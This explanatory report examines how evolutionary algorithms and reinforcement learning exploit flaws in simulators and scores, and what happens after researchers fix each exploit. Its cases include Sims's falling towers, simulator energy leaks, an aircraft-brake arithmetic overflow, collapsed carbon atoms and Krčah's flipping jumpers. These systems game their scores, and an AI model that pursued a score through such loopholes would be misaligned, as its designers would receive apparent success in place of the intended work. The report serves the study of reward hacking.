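# Successive exploits after researchers fixed bugs in artificial evolution and classic reinforcement learning

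## How evolution and reinforcement learning exploit a score, and what a fix changes

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning are two families of methods for finding solutions by trial and error. Researchers supply a task, usually inside a simulator or a game, and an automatic score. The computer tries a very large number of candidate behaviours and builds on the ones that score well. The approach is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand what a good solution looks like. But a behaviour can score well without being a good solution. In 1994, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed over the ground, hoping for walkers, and got tall towers that scored well by falling over.

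An exploit is behaviour that scores well through a flaw in the simulator, the score or the test, without doing what the researchers wanted. Many writers call this reward hacking, or specification gaming, which *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The intended behaviour is whatever the researchers said they wanted. A fix is a change researchers make to the simulator, the score, the test or the rules to stop an exploit they have noticed. After a fix, the system may do the task as intended, or it may find a different exploit, called a successive exploit.

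### Two kinds of search

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, such as control programs for a legged robot, and runs each one in a simulator. It scores each run with a rule called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from the field, gives the example of the distance a robot walks before it falls. The algorithm discards low scorers and makes high scorers parents, without examining how any candidate got its score. It copies the parents with small random changes, often mixing parts of two parents, then scores the new generation and repeats the cycle for many generations.

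Some experiments in artificial life have no explicit fitness function. Small self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, and those that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. Replication speed therefore acts as a score, whether or not the researchers want it to.

In reinforcement learning an agent acts step by step. At each step it receives information about its surroundings, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links situations to actions, and training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. The agent must also try actions that look worse, since otherwise it would never come across better ones. What training maximises is the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

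*G* = *R*₁ + γ*R*₂ + γ²*R*₃ + …

Here γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. The formula explains many exploits. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. That equals a reward of 100 received immediately and exceeds the same reward received at the end of a long course, so an agent that has found a way to collect 1 point at every step gains nothing by finishing the course.

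Artificial evolution typically scores a whole lifetime with one number, while reinforcement learning can use the rewards of individual steps. In both, only these numbers guide the search.

Neither method is sure to find the highest possible score. Both work outward from what they already have, and both can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere. Some solutions are also much easier to reach than others. In an experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small robots that were supposed to drive towards a light. In the textbook solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, and the robot steers towards the light in a series of slight corrections. Many of the evolved robots got there by spinning in eccentric loops instead. Analysis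 showed that the settings that produce spinning fill an extremely large part of the search space, whereas the textbook solution needs a delicate balance and occupies a tiny part of it. Spinning was not an exploit, because the robots did reach the light, and it coped better with corners and with differences between individual robots. But exploits are often easier to reach for the same reason. For example, it is easier to evolve a tall tower that falls over than a walker whose limbs and joints move in rhythm.

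The strength of a search also affects which solutions it can reach. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer meant. Improving the learner can therefore make a score fail even after it has worked well for years.

The loophole exists before any learning begins. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for designing rewards automatically, examined the walking and crawling rewards that come with HumanoidBench, a standard set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Nine of 67 learned policies scored above 75% on these rewards, and two of the paper's authors, acting as raters, found all nine unnatural. Two raters are not many, but the team also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in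 place, and these earned comparable reward without any learning.

### Three places for a fix

Suppose researchers want a simulated robot to carry parcels from a shelf through a doorway. A sensor in the doorway adds a point whenever a parcel crosses it. If something goes wrong, the researchers can change the simulated world, the score, or the conditions of testing and selection.

The simulated world consists of the physics, the objects and the rules. An error in the collision code might make a parcel jammed against the door frame jitter back and forth across the sensor. The researchers can correct the code, or they can leave the physics alone and change the score so that the sensor counts each parcel only once. The conditions of testing and selection are the circumstances under which a candidate earns its score and the rules that decide which candidates stay. If the parcels are always in the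 same positions, a robot may do well by repeating a fixed sequence of movements without using its camera. Shuffling the parcels stops that without changing the physics or the scoring.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, use a coarser division. They write that researchers generally have to revise a flawed reward, and usually have to repair an environment that is too loosely constrained. They call the boundary fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task. For example, giving a player points for picking up items along a path is a sensible way to draw it forward, unless the items reappear after each collection. The jammed parcel is just as ambiguous, since changing either the physics or the score would fix it. So where researchers chose to make a fix is weak evidence of where the "real" flaw lay.

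### A ranking with four entries

Suppose the parcel robot can learn four behaviours. If it does nothing, a conveyor belt still pushes ten parcels through the door, for a score of 10. If it carries parcels through as intended, it adds 30 more, for a score of 40. In exploit B, the robot carries one parcel back and forth through the doorway and scores 60. In exploit A, it jams a parcel against the door frame, lets it jitter, and scores 100.

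| Behaviour | Original score | After the collision code is corrected | After each parcel also counts only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A: jammed parcel | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| Exploit B: one parcel to and fro | 60 | 60 | 11 |
| Intended behaviour: carrying parcels | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Doing nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A search that can reach all four behaviours ends at A. When the researchers correct the collision code, A drops to 11 and B, which was always available but scored less than A, now scores highest. When they also count each parcel only once, B drops too and the intended behaviour scores highest for the first time. After each fix, the same search runs again with a different behaviour scoring highest, so the robot doesn't need to respond to the fix or look for a way round it.

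Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an online article about the design of advanced AI, generalises the point. If designers block the best option, the next best may be a very similar one that just escapes the block. For this to keep happening, according to the article, the search must be able to move from a blocked option to a neighbour that satisfies the same criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list the neighbours, and the designers must lack an exact test of what they want. In noughts and crosses, a designer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and be certain that none gets around the ban. Chess is too large to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need endless patches to specify which final positions are good. A physics simulator with a rough measure of "walking" is too rich to check exhaustively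 and also lacks an exact test of success.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) formalise this worry in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They treat the score as a proxy for a true reward, and call the proxy unhackable if increasing its expected total can never mean decreasing the true reward's expected total. The original parcel score fails this test, because moving from honest carrying to exploit B raises the score from 40 to 60 and cuts the robot's own deliveries from 30 to 1. After both fixes, the score passes for these four behaviours. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist for a finite list of policies. Over all policies, including those that choose their actions partly at random, a proxy that doesn't rank every policy just as the true reward does can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, and a learner can learn nothing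 from a constant score. The theorem establishes that harmful improvements exist among the possible policies, but not whether a particular search will find them.

### Where the simple ranking misleads

In the table, each fix appears to remove one exploit, but the order of the fixes matters. If the researchers had started by counting each parcel only once, A and B would both have fallen to 11. The error in the collision code would have remained, harmless and probably unnoticed, and there would have been no successive exploit. So the length of such a chain depends on how broad the first fix was as well as how many flaws the set-up contained.

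A fix can also create a new exploit. Suppose that, to stop the shuttling, the researchers drop the door sensor and instead reward the distance of each parcel from its shelf. A robot that hurls parcels into the far corner of the room may now score highest, though hurling earned nothing extra under the old score. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily a rewritten measure can still be exploited. If a designer wants a red toy brick placed on a blue one but rewards only the height of the red brick's bottom face, a robot can flip the brick over. The designer must also require that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face, and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick.

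The hardest problem to fix arises when every known exploit is gone and the intended behaviour scores highest, but the search cannot reach it. The parcel robot has to find a parcel, grip it, lift it and steer through the door. If random movements never bring a parcel that far, every early attempt scores 10 and the search has no higher-scoring attempt to build on. In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it out. Dharna and colleagues report that agents succeed too rarely to learn anything from a reward given only for achieving this goal.

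The usual remedy is a shaping reward, which is extra reward for intermediate steps, such as a fraction of a point for touching a parcel. But a robot can collect that reward repeatedly by touching the parcel again and again. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's purpose, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from. So researchers may remove an exploit, find that the system learns nothing, and then add a shaping reward that makes the next exploit possible.

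In practice they use trial and error: they propose a reward, train a policy, look at its behaviour, revise the reward and repeat. According to the same paper, some jokingly call this "graduate student descent". A commenter on the Arbital article thought it unlikely that anyone would build advanced systems by maximising a score and ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, but adjustment by hand has been normal in research. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers eight publications whose authors explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams had started from a weighted sum and then changed the weights or the terms by hand until the car drove acceptably. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners who use evolutionary algorithms to expect to discover specification failures one after another.

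### Four outcomes of a fix

A case is one documented story of an exploit, with any fixes and later exploits. After each fix, one of four things can follow:

1. Intended behaviour: the system does what the researchers had said they wanted. If they wanted an agent to explore a map, exploring the map is enough, even if the agent never wins the game.
2. Successive exploit: a different exploit appears.
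3. Abandoned: the researchers give up the attempt before they obtain the intended behaviour.
4. Not reported: the source describes the fix, or mentions that there was one, and leaves out what the system did afterwards.

A case can include several of these outcomes. William Punch and a group of physicists were evolving arrangements of carbon atoms when they fixed one exploit, met another and then ended the collaboration. Their case therefore includes both a successive exploit and an abandonment. A longer case may include two or three successive exploits before the intended behaviour appears or the source's account ends.

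That silence is common, and it isn't evidence of success. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers by convention present the final, successful experiments as if they were the only ones. Papers can also leave out details of the set-up. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found that only one of ten papers it examined closely gave a thorough account of its reward function, discount rate, stopping conditions and time step.

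## Errors in the physics simulator

A physics simulator calculates how bodies move under forces such as gravity, friction and the pull of a muscle. Real motion is continuous, but the simulator calculates it in jumps called time steps. At each step, it adds up the forces on every part and uses them, with the part's current position and velocity, to calculate where the part will be a moment later. Shorter steps follow the true motion more closely but take more computing, and an evolutionary run may simulate tens of thousands of creatures. Researchers therefore pick a step that is accurate enough for ordinary movement, but an evolutionary algorithm also tries very strange movements and keeps any that score well.

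### Where the extra energy comes from

The simplest way to take a step is the Euler method, which treats velocity and acceleration as constant until the step ends. For a part with position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, and a step of length *h*:

*x*(new) = *x* + *hv*

*v*(new) = *v* + *ha*

A weight bouncing on a frictionless spring has acceleration −ω²*x*, where *x* is its displacement from rest and ω measures how fast it oscillates. Its total energy should stay constant, but putting that acceleration into the two equations shows that each Euler step multiplies the energy by 1 + ω²*h*², where *h* is the length of the step. With steps of a hundredth of a second and ω = 1, or about six seconds per cycle, the weight gains roughly 10% in energy over ten seconds. If it oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows about 21,000-fold in the same time. A creature with muscles and joints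 is more complicated, but the error also grows much faster when its parts move quickly.

Collisions are another source of error. A simple simulator checks for contact only at the end of each step. With steps of a fiftieth of a second, a foot moving down at 5 metres per second travels 10 centimetres between checks, so it can be above the ground at one check and well below the surface at the next. Many simulators then push it out as a compressed spring would. A real foot would have had to do work to compress that spring, but the simulated foot met no resistance on the way down, so the push adds energy to the system.

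Numbers can also become too large for the fixed amount of memory a computer gives each one. Depending on the type of number, the result may wrap round to a small value or become "infinity", and further arithmetic on infinity can produce a special value called "not a number". A test of whether this value is greater than a limit is always false, so a scoring program that penalises forces above a limit may give no penalty when the calculated force is "not a number".

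### Movements too fast for the time step

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, with muscles at their joints driven by a network of simple computing units. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first calculated movement with the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. When he selected for swimming, some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts so quickly that errors in the calculation accumulated and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When he selected for jumping, some knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered a bug in the collision code and threw them into the air. The two exploits came from runs with different goals, so neither followed a fix for the other. After Sims patched the flaws, his creatures eventually evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics.

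The simulator Sims described in 1994 had replaced the Euler method with an adaptive one, Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg, which samples the forces at several points within a step and estimates its own error. If the estimate is too large, it takes a shorter step. The simulator usually took between one and five steps for each thirtieth of a second. It also shortened a step if body parts had sunk too far into the ground or into each other. Since the Euler version came first, the adaptive method was very probably the fix for the twitching, or a large part of it. It applies to any movement, by any body part, that is too fast for the current step.

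With this simulator, the swimming runs produced creatures that paddled, wagged their tails or wound through the water like snakes. The jumping runs produced less variety, but simple jumpers did emerge. Sims still warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaks energy, even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not the most practical one. Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, published the details of the two exploits 24 years later. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) also mentions "Virtual Creature Bloopers", a set of filmed outtakes that show unexpected methods of cheating.

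Adjusting a simulator's time step doesn't prevent exploits if the adjustment depends on the wrong property. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots from several materials, partly because they suspected that rigid parts had kept earlier evolved creatures simple. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be from the number of cells in a robot's body, using shorter steps for robots with more cells. According to Lehman and colleagues, robots evolved with only a few cells and so were simulated with long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision, and the corrective force pushed them up again. This repeated cycle made the robots vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.

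Sims's adaptive method adjusted the simulation's accuracy using an estimate of the actual error. Cheney's simulator instead used the number of cells in the robot's body, which is only a rough guide to the error. Because evolution could change that number, it could also change how accurately each robot was simulated.

The team raised the minimum size of a robot, adjusted the calculation of the time step so that robots sank less, and increased the damping on contact with the ground, which drains energy from a bounce. The size limit alone would have ruled out the robots the team had seen, but a body just above the limit might still have gained from the same error. The other two changes reduce the gain for bodies of any size. Lehman and colleagues don't separate the effects of the three changes or describe the robots that evolved afterwards, so the outcome of this fix counts as not reported.

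### Checks instead of repairs

Researchers who use somebody else's simulator often can't change how it calculates each time step. Taylor and Massey faced this limitation when they rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, as described in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. They used MathEngine, a commercial physics engine (a ready-made simulator that other programs can use), and generally ran it with steps of 0.05 seconds.

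The researchers tried to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still evolved whose movements were too violent for the engine to handle at that step length. The engine keeps a body in one piece by solving for the forces that hold its joints together. When the solver failed, the engine produced wrong velocities and the creature's parts flew off in random directions.

A shorter time step would have made the engine more stable. But a typical run, with 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations, already took four to eight hours on one PC, and halving the step would have roughly doubled the number of steps to calculate. Taylor and Massey instead used warnings that the engine could issue when a breakdown was near. They counted each creature's warnings and stopped its simulation once the count passed a threshold. They also immediately stopped simulating any creature that showed signs of having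 already exploded, such as very high velocities.

With these checks in place, the runs produced creatures that swam like snakes or corkscrews, and others that crawled with their whole body or pushed themselves along with limbs. The checks removed creatures whose errors were large enough to notice, but they didn't repair the engine, so a creature that gained a little from an error without triggering a warning could still have passed.

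Taylor and Massey doubted that a better engine would remove the need for such checks. The next version of MathEngine seemed much more stable to them, but every engine they had tried, including a competitor called Havok, was unstable in some situations. They thought evolutionary algorithms, by their nature, would almost inevitably run into these weaknesses. Two engines from around 2000 are a narrow basis for a general rule, and engines have changed since, but the reasoning isn't specific to those engines. Developers test the situations they expect, whereas an evolutionary algorithm produces thousands of bodies that nobody designed and favours whichever ones score best. Despite these problems, Taylor and Massey did evolve swimmers and crawlers.

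Thomas Ray used the same version of MathEngine but had no fitness function. He chose the parents of each generation by eye, for their looks and movements. Taylor and Massey report that he deliberately selected some creatures whose parts flew apart and then returned to their proper places, and rejected those that never recovered. The engine was making the same kind of error, but it wasn't an exploit here because Ray liked the result.

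### Walls and gravity

Some exploits depend on a single faulty rule rather than on the simulation's general accuracy. NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives) is a 2005 video game in which players train robots that evolve as the game runs. Players can put walls around the robots to teach them to get around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them walk up and over the walls. A little-known bug in Torque, the game engine that NERO used, caused this. After the team dealt with the bug, the robots walked around the walls, as intended.

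The fix was narrow and worked at the first attempt, perhaps partly because the task left few other options. A robot that can no longer go over a wall has to go around it to reach the other side, as the designers wanted.

*Genetic Robots* (2006) is a programmer's first-hand account of trying to evolve a walking machine from weights and springs in a two-dimensional world. Two earlier scoring rules had produced machines that fell over or collapsed, so the programmer switched to rewarding the distance covered in a fixed time. This produced a machine that bounced along on one end like a pogo stick.

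The programmer guessed that the bounce needed a particular strength of gravity and varied that strength between generations, much as other researchers add noise to a simulator, but the pogo stick kept bouncing. Later the programmer saw a robot spin suspiciously as it fell and found a mistake in the code. Gravity should pull on an object in proportion to its mass, so that light and heavy objects fall at the same rate. The code had left mass out of the force, so heavy objects fell more slowly. The pogo stick had evolved a very heavy top and depended on this error. Varying gravity hadn't helped, presumably because the heavy end fell too slowly at every setting.

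Correcting the gravity formula permanently stopped the pogo stick from working. Evolution next produced a leaning triangle that moved along but couldn't stop or turn back. The programmer then brought back the walls and made touching one reverse the timing of the muscles, and evolution returned to a stick. This stick was unstable under correct gravity and fell flat, starting as far to one side as possible to gain distance from the fall. Correcting gravity hadn't prevented this exploit because falling over, unlike the pogo stick, didn't need wrong gravity. A walking machine appeared only when the score ignored up to the first half of the distance travelled, so that an initial fall counted for little.

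### An aircraft brake with suspiciously good scores

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, tried to evolve programs to control a braking system for landing aircraft. An incoming aircraft hooks onto a cable attached to two drums, and the program sets the brake pressure on them. Strong braking stresses the aircraft, the cable and the pilot, while weak braking lets the aircraft run too far. Feldt expected evolution to take many generations to solve the problem, but Lehman and colleagues recount that nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Feldt found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator.

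There are two versions of what Feldt found. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, which Feldt co-wrote, the programs produced forces so large that the number overflowed to zero, and the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt instead wrote that the programs got a perfect score by outputting "not a number" at a crucial step. The thesis was written much closer to the experiment, and its version fits better with the kind of arithmetic the brake programs used, in which a result that is too large normally becomes infinity, not zero. In both versions, a failure in the arithmetic was scored as excellent braking.

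Feldt repaired the fault. According to the thesis, he also searched the simulator again for other faults before restarting the experiment. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) reports 80 programs, each the best from a separate run with a population of 1,000 over 200 generations. Feldt tested every program on 10,000 landings with different combinations of mass and speed. A program failed a landing if the aircraft ran past 335 metres, the force on the cable exceeded 360 kilonewtons, the pilot experienced more than 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity, or the force on the hook exceeded what the aircraft could bear. The programs succeeded in 87% of landings on average, with individual programs ranging from 64% to 96%.

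These imperfect results are fairly good evidence that the exploit was gone, because a program that could still break the arithmetic should have had a perfect score again. The failures also made physical sense. Many programs braked light, fast aircraft too hard, and many had trouble with the heaviest, fastest ones, which have the most energy to lose. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, extended the set to 400 programs. None of them exceeded the cable limit, though they still broke the other limits. Some programs were gentler on the pilot but had more overruns, and others did the opposite.

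So the system moved from an exploit to real but unreliable braking. In his thesis, Feldt concluded that the task had proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm. The repaired simulator still ignored the inertia of the hydraulics and the way an aircraft can oscillate on an elastic tape. But an inaccuracy affects the search only if exploiting it improves the score, and nothing in the results suggests that this happened with either one.

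### The carbon search

William Punch and the physicists were searching for new arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a low-energy structure like a buckyball, which is a hollow carbon cage. Atoms tend to settle into low-energy arrangements, so low energy suggests that a structure could be stable. The fitness function was the energy calculated by the physicists' well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms.

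Lehman and colleagues report that the evolutionary algorithm found arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at a single point in space. The physicists were irritated and asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics. Punch's team asked in return why the physics model didn't rule out that case.

A respectable model can fail this way because its makers fit it to realistic distances. The Buckingham potential, a standard formula for the energy between two atoms at distance *r*, is a good illustration, though the physicists' own model may have failed differently:

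*V*(*r*) = *A*e^(−*Br*) − *C*/*r*⁶

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are positive constants that researchers choose to match measurements. The exponential term represents repulsion and the other term attraction. At ordinary distances the formula is realistic, and atoms that come too close repel each other. But as *r* approaches zero, the repulsion can never exceed *A* while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. A structure of 60 atoms has 1,770 pairs, and placing all the atoms at one point gives every pair this physically impossible energy. A physicist who calculated the energy of only plausible structures would never see the problem.

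The physicists patched their model to prevent atoms from occupying the same place, and the team ran the evolution again. The new structures again had excellent energies but violated another physical law. Lehman and colleagues don't name the law, but they say the result revealed another gap in the simulator. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The team repaired the carbon model only once. A third or fourth version might have worked, since Sims had to fix more than one flaw before his creatures stopped exploiting his simulator. But a patch against superimposed atoms deals with only one kind of impossible structure and doesn't make the energies of other strange structures more reliable. The physicists had no list of those structures, and each further exploit would have required another round of work.

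Errors were also harder for these researchers to spot than for most. Anyone can see that something is wrong when a robot walks up a wall, but the search was supposed to find unfamiliar carbon structures with unusually low energy, so it takes an expert to tell a discovery from an error in the model.

### Why some repairs held

The breadth of a repair explains part of the difference. Sims's adaptive method dealt with fast movements of every kind, and Feldt looked for similar faults before he restarted, whereas the carbon patch excluded the structure the physicists had just seen. But NERO's developers also succeeded by removing a single bug. A narrow repair can work if the rest of the simulator is sound in the situations the search is likely to reach. NERO's robots moved on a floor among walls, conditions that game engines routinely handle. The carbon search could place atoms anywhere, including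 in many arrangements for which nobody had checked the model.

The outcome of fixing a bug also depends on what else the search can find. Many different bodies can swim, so Sims's algorithm had many ways to score well without exploiting the simulator. But nobody knows how many low-energy carbon structures Punch's algorithm could have reached, or whether any would have been new.

These explanations fit the cases, but no one has tested them by giving the same flawed simulator a narrow repair in one set of runs and a broad repair in another. The teams also differed in how much effort they could spend and how easily they could recognise a bad result. Even in a correct simulator, creatures can obey the laws of physics and still earn their score in unintended ways, as Sims's tall towers could by falling over.

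## Measures of walking, swimming and jumping

Even when the physics is sound, researchers need a number to measure walking or jumping. They usually choose something easy to calculate, such as how far a creature's centre of mass (the average position of all the material in its body) moves. Walking moves the centre of mass, but so does falling over or unfolding. To stop such exploits, researchers had to change what they measured or the creature's starting position.

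### Falling over as a way to travel

Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and some evolved into towers that fell over. Lehman and colleagues say he had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movements. Some of the towers also somersaulted as they fell, which carried them further.

Falling scored well because a tall creature's centre of mass moves far sideways as it falls. If the creature is modelled as a uniform pole of height *H* standing on its foot, its centre of mass moves sideways by *H*/2 when it falls flat. Over ten seconds, that is an average speed of *H*/20 per second. A tower 4 metres tall scores 0.2 metres per second and one twice as tall scores 0.4, with almost no work by the muscles. A mutation that lengthens the body therefore raises the score at once, whereas one that lengthens a leg helps a walker only if the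 joints already move with suitable timing.

Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before he scored it. He ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the centre of mass reached a stable minimum height. A leaning body can't brace its foot against the ground without friction, and its limbs sag without muscle forces. A creature could still fall over once scoring began, but it first had to use its muscles to lift itself.

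This fix removes stored energy without forbidding any particular shape, so it works for arches and crooked stacks as well as towers. In principle, a tower with a wide base can still settle with its centre of mass high and then push itself over, but Sims did not mention any creature that did so.

With the settling step in place, Sims typically bred populations of 300 for 50 to 100 generations and kept the best fifth of each generation. He ran many separate evolutions, because creatures within a run tended to become alike, and inspected the most successful ones from each. A surprising number were simple and shuffled or hobbled along fairly fast. Some walked rather like lizards on the corners of their blocks, and some rocked their whole bodies forward by wagging a limb in the air. More complex creatures moved like inchworms, crawled on leg-like limbs or hopped by raising and lowering their arms.

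Sims used "walking" loosely, for any way of moving over land, so a block that rocks itself along counts, and by his standard the fix led to the intended behaviour. If he had asked for legs, the rocking block would have been a successive exploit. Sims published a selection of his best creatures rather than a success rate, so nobody can tell how many runs produced something useful.

The result doesn't seem to have been unique to Sims's simulator. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami describe a reconstruction of his system that used ready-made physics engines and produced many of the same ways of walking, along with a few others. The team then bred creatures to throw a block as far as possible from their own bodies. One of these, the "acrobat", started on top of the block, jerked itself into a somersault and released the block at its highest point, so that the rotation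 became forward speed. Sims had wanted to stop creatures from tumbling their way to a good score, but Chaumont and colleagues wanted a variety of throwing techniques and welcomed this one.

### A contest for a cube

In a separate set of experiments, Sims placed two creatures on opposite sides of a cube and gave them eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. The score depended on how close each creature ended up. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the final distances of the two creatures from the centre of the cube, then the first creature's score is

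*f*₁ = 1 + (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/(*d*₁ + *d*₂)

and the second creature's is the same with the distances exchanged. A creature that finishes half a metre away while its opponent is 1.5 metres away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. When both creatures touched the cube, Sims gave extra credit to the one that surrounded it more.

A tall tower could do well in this contest by toppling onto the cube, which Sims considered inelegant. He again let each body settle under gravity beforehand. He also made each creature start behind a plane that sloped up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back.

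The size of that handicap depends on the plane's slope. If the plane rises at 45 degrees, a tower 2 metres tall must start 2 metres behind the plane's lower edge. When it falls forward, its top lands exactly at that edge, where a flat creature could have started, so the tower gains nothing from its height. At 60 degrees, the same tower starts only about 1.15 metres back, and its top lands 85 centimetres beyond the edge.

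Some creatures still reached the cube by falling forward, stretching out as they fell and landing on top of it. Others extended an arm, rolled, or crawled like an inchworm, and a few walked on leg-like limbs. Falling is a borderline exploit. The creatures had already settled, so they had to use their muscles somewhat to fall, and Sims listed falling among the methods of reaching the cube without calling it a cheat. His stated aim was control of the cube rather than any particular way of reaching it.

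There was a better strategy than falling. When Sims played the best creatures from many runs against each other, the overall winner batted the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other. A creature that always falls on the same spot gains little if its opponent has already moved the cube. Competition can therefore make a crude trick less useful without the researcher changing anything. But it doesn't do so reliably, because in some runs one of the two competing populations never evolved an effective challenge to the other.

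### Three ways to measure a jump

Peter Krčah, a computer scientist in Prague, built on Sims's work in a different simulator, breeding creatures to jump as high as possible. Lehman and colleagues report that he at first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were reasonable creatures, about 15 centimetres tall, that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But occasionally a run produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still.

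Krčah fixed the measure by identifying the block that was closest to the ground at the start and scoring the greatest distance between that block and the ground during the test. The bottom block of a motionless tower never leaves the ground, so the tower now scores nothing.

In the next experiments, some extremely tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before by falling over. The scores alone looked like a great improvement in jumping, but Krčah saw the falls when he watched the creatures. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot into the air. The score was the foot's height, because the foot was the block that had started lowest.

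The illustrative numbers below compare Krčah's two measures with one that Sims used for jumping, the greatest height reached by whichever part of the creature is lowest at each moment. The tower is 100 centimetres tall. The pole has nearly all its weight in its head, which is centred 60 centimetres above the foot and extends 5 centimetres in each direction. The pole appears twice because it can turn over in two ways. It can topple with its foot on the ground until its head lands and then swing the foot over, or it can kick off and turn over in mid-air.

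| Behaviour | Highest centre of gravity (cm) | Highest point of the block that began lowest (cm) | Highest point of whichever part is lowest (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tower | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pole that topples, then swings its foot over | 60 | 65 | 0 |
| Pole that turns over in mid-air | 60 | 65 | about 40 |
| Real jump of 7 cm | about 15 | 7 | 7 |

Under the original measure, the pole scores 60 whether it flips or stands still, so flipping earns nothing extra. Krčah's fix removed the reward for standing still but created one for turning upside down. His new measure works for a body that stays upright, because the block that starts lowest remains lowest. If the body turns over, that block, a foot, is at the top, but the measure still tracks it.

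Sims's measure gives a real jump a higher score than the static tower or the toppling pole, because the tower and the pole always have some part on the ground. The mid-air flip is harder to exclude. The head takes about a third of a second to fall from 60 centimetres to the ground. If the pole makes half a turn in that time, it is level when the head has dropped only about 14 centimetres, and at that moment every part of the creature is more than 40 centimetres up. Krčah's creature did kick its foot off the ground, so Sims's measure might not have excluded it.

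Sims also suggested averaging the height of the lowest part over the whole test. In a ten-second test, the mid-air flip averages about 0.7 centimetres, because the pole spends nearly all of the time lying on the ground. A creature that repeats its 7-centimetre jump and is in the air half the time beats the flip with an average of about 2.3 centimetres, but a creature that jumps only once averages 0.1 centimetres and loses to it. The average therefore selects for repeated jumping, which most researchers would want, but gives little advantage to the first creature that manages a single small jump.

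Lehman and colleagues end their account with the flipping pole and report no further fix. In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) compared two evolutionary algorithms on walking, jumping, swimming and following a light. For each task, he set a winning score and counted how many creatures an algorithm had to test before one reached it. He ran each configuration 30 times, for 100 generations, and found that his algorithm reached a given score about twice as fast as a standard one.

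The slides for that talk don't give the formula for jumping or mention towers or poles. Krčah may have repaired the measure again by then, but the speed comparison isn't evidence that he had, because an algorithm can also reach an exploit faster. This report therefore classifies the outcome of his fix as a successive exploit and what followed it as not reported.

### The head as a third foot

Sims and Krčah changed the quantity they measured or the starting conditions. Researchers can also keep the original measure and add penalties for behavior they don't want. *Emergent Morphology* describes how Jeffrey Ventrella did this with animated stick-like figures that he bred to move along. Some figures swung their heads wildly to shift their weight, and some used the head as a foot. Both behaviors look wrong in an animated character.

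Ventrella added further terms to the score. One rewarded a high average head position, and another penalised head movement, which *Emergent Morphology* defines as the total length of the head's path. A third discouraged the head from hitting things. He kept the reward for travelling constant and experimented with the weights of the other terms.

When the penalty for head movement was too heavy, the population converged on not moving. Suppose a figure earns 1 point for each metre it travels and loses 0.4 points for each metre of its head's path. A smooth walker whose head traces 1.2 metres for every metre travelled gains 0.52 points per metre. A clumsy walker whose head traces 3 metres for every metre travelled loses 0.2 points per metre, and a motionless figure scores zero. Smooth walking scores best, but the first walkers to evolve are likely to be clumsy, so they score lower than figures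 that stay still.

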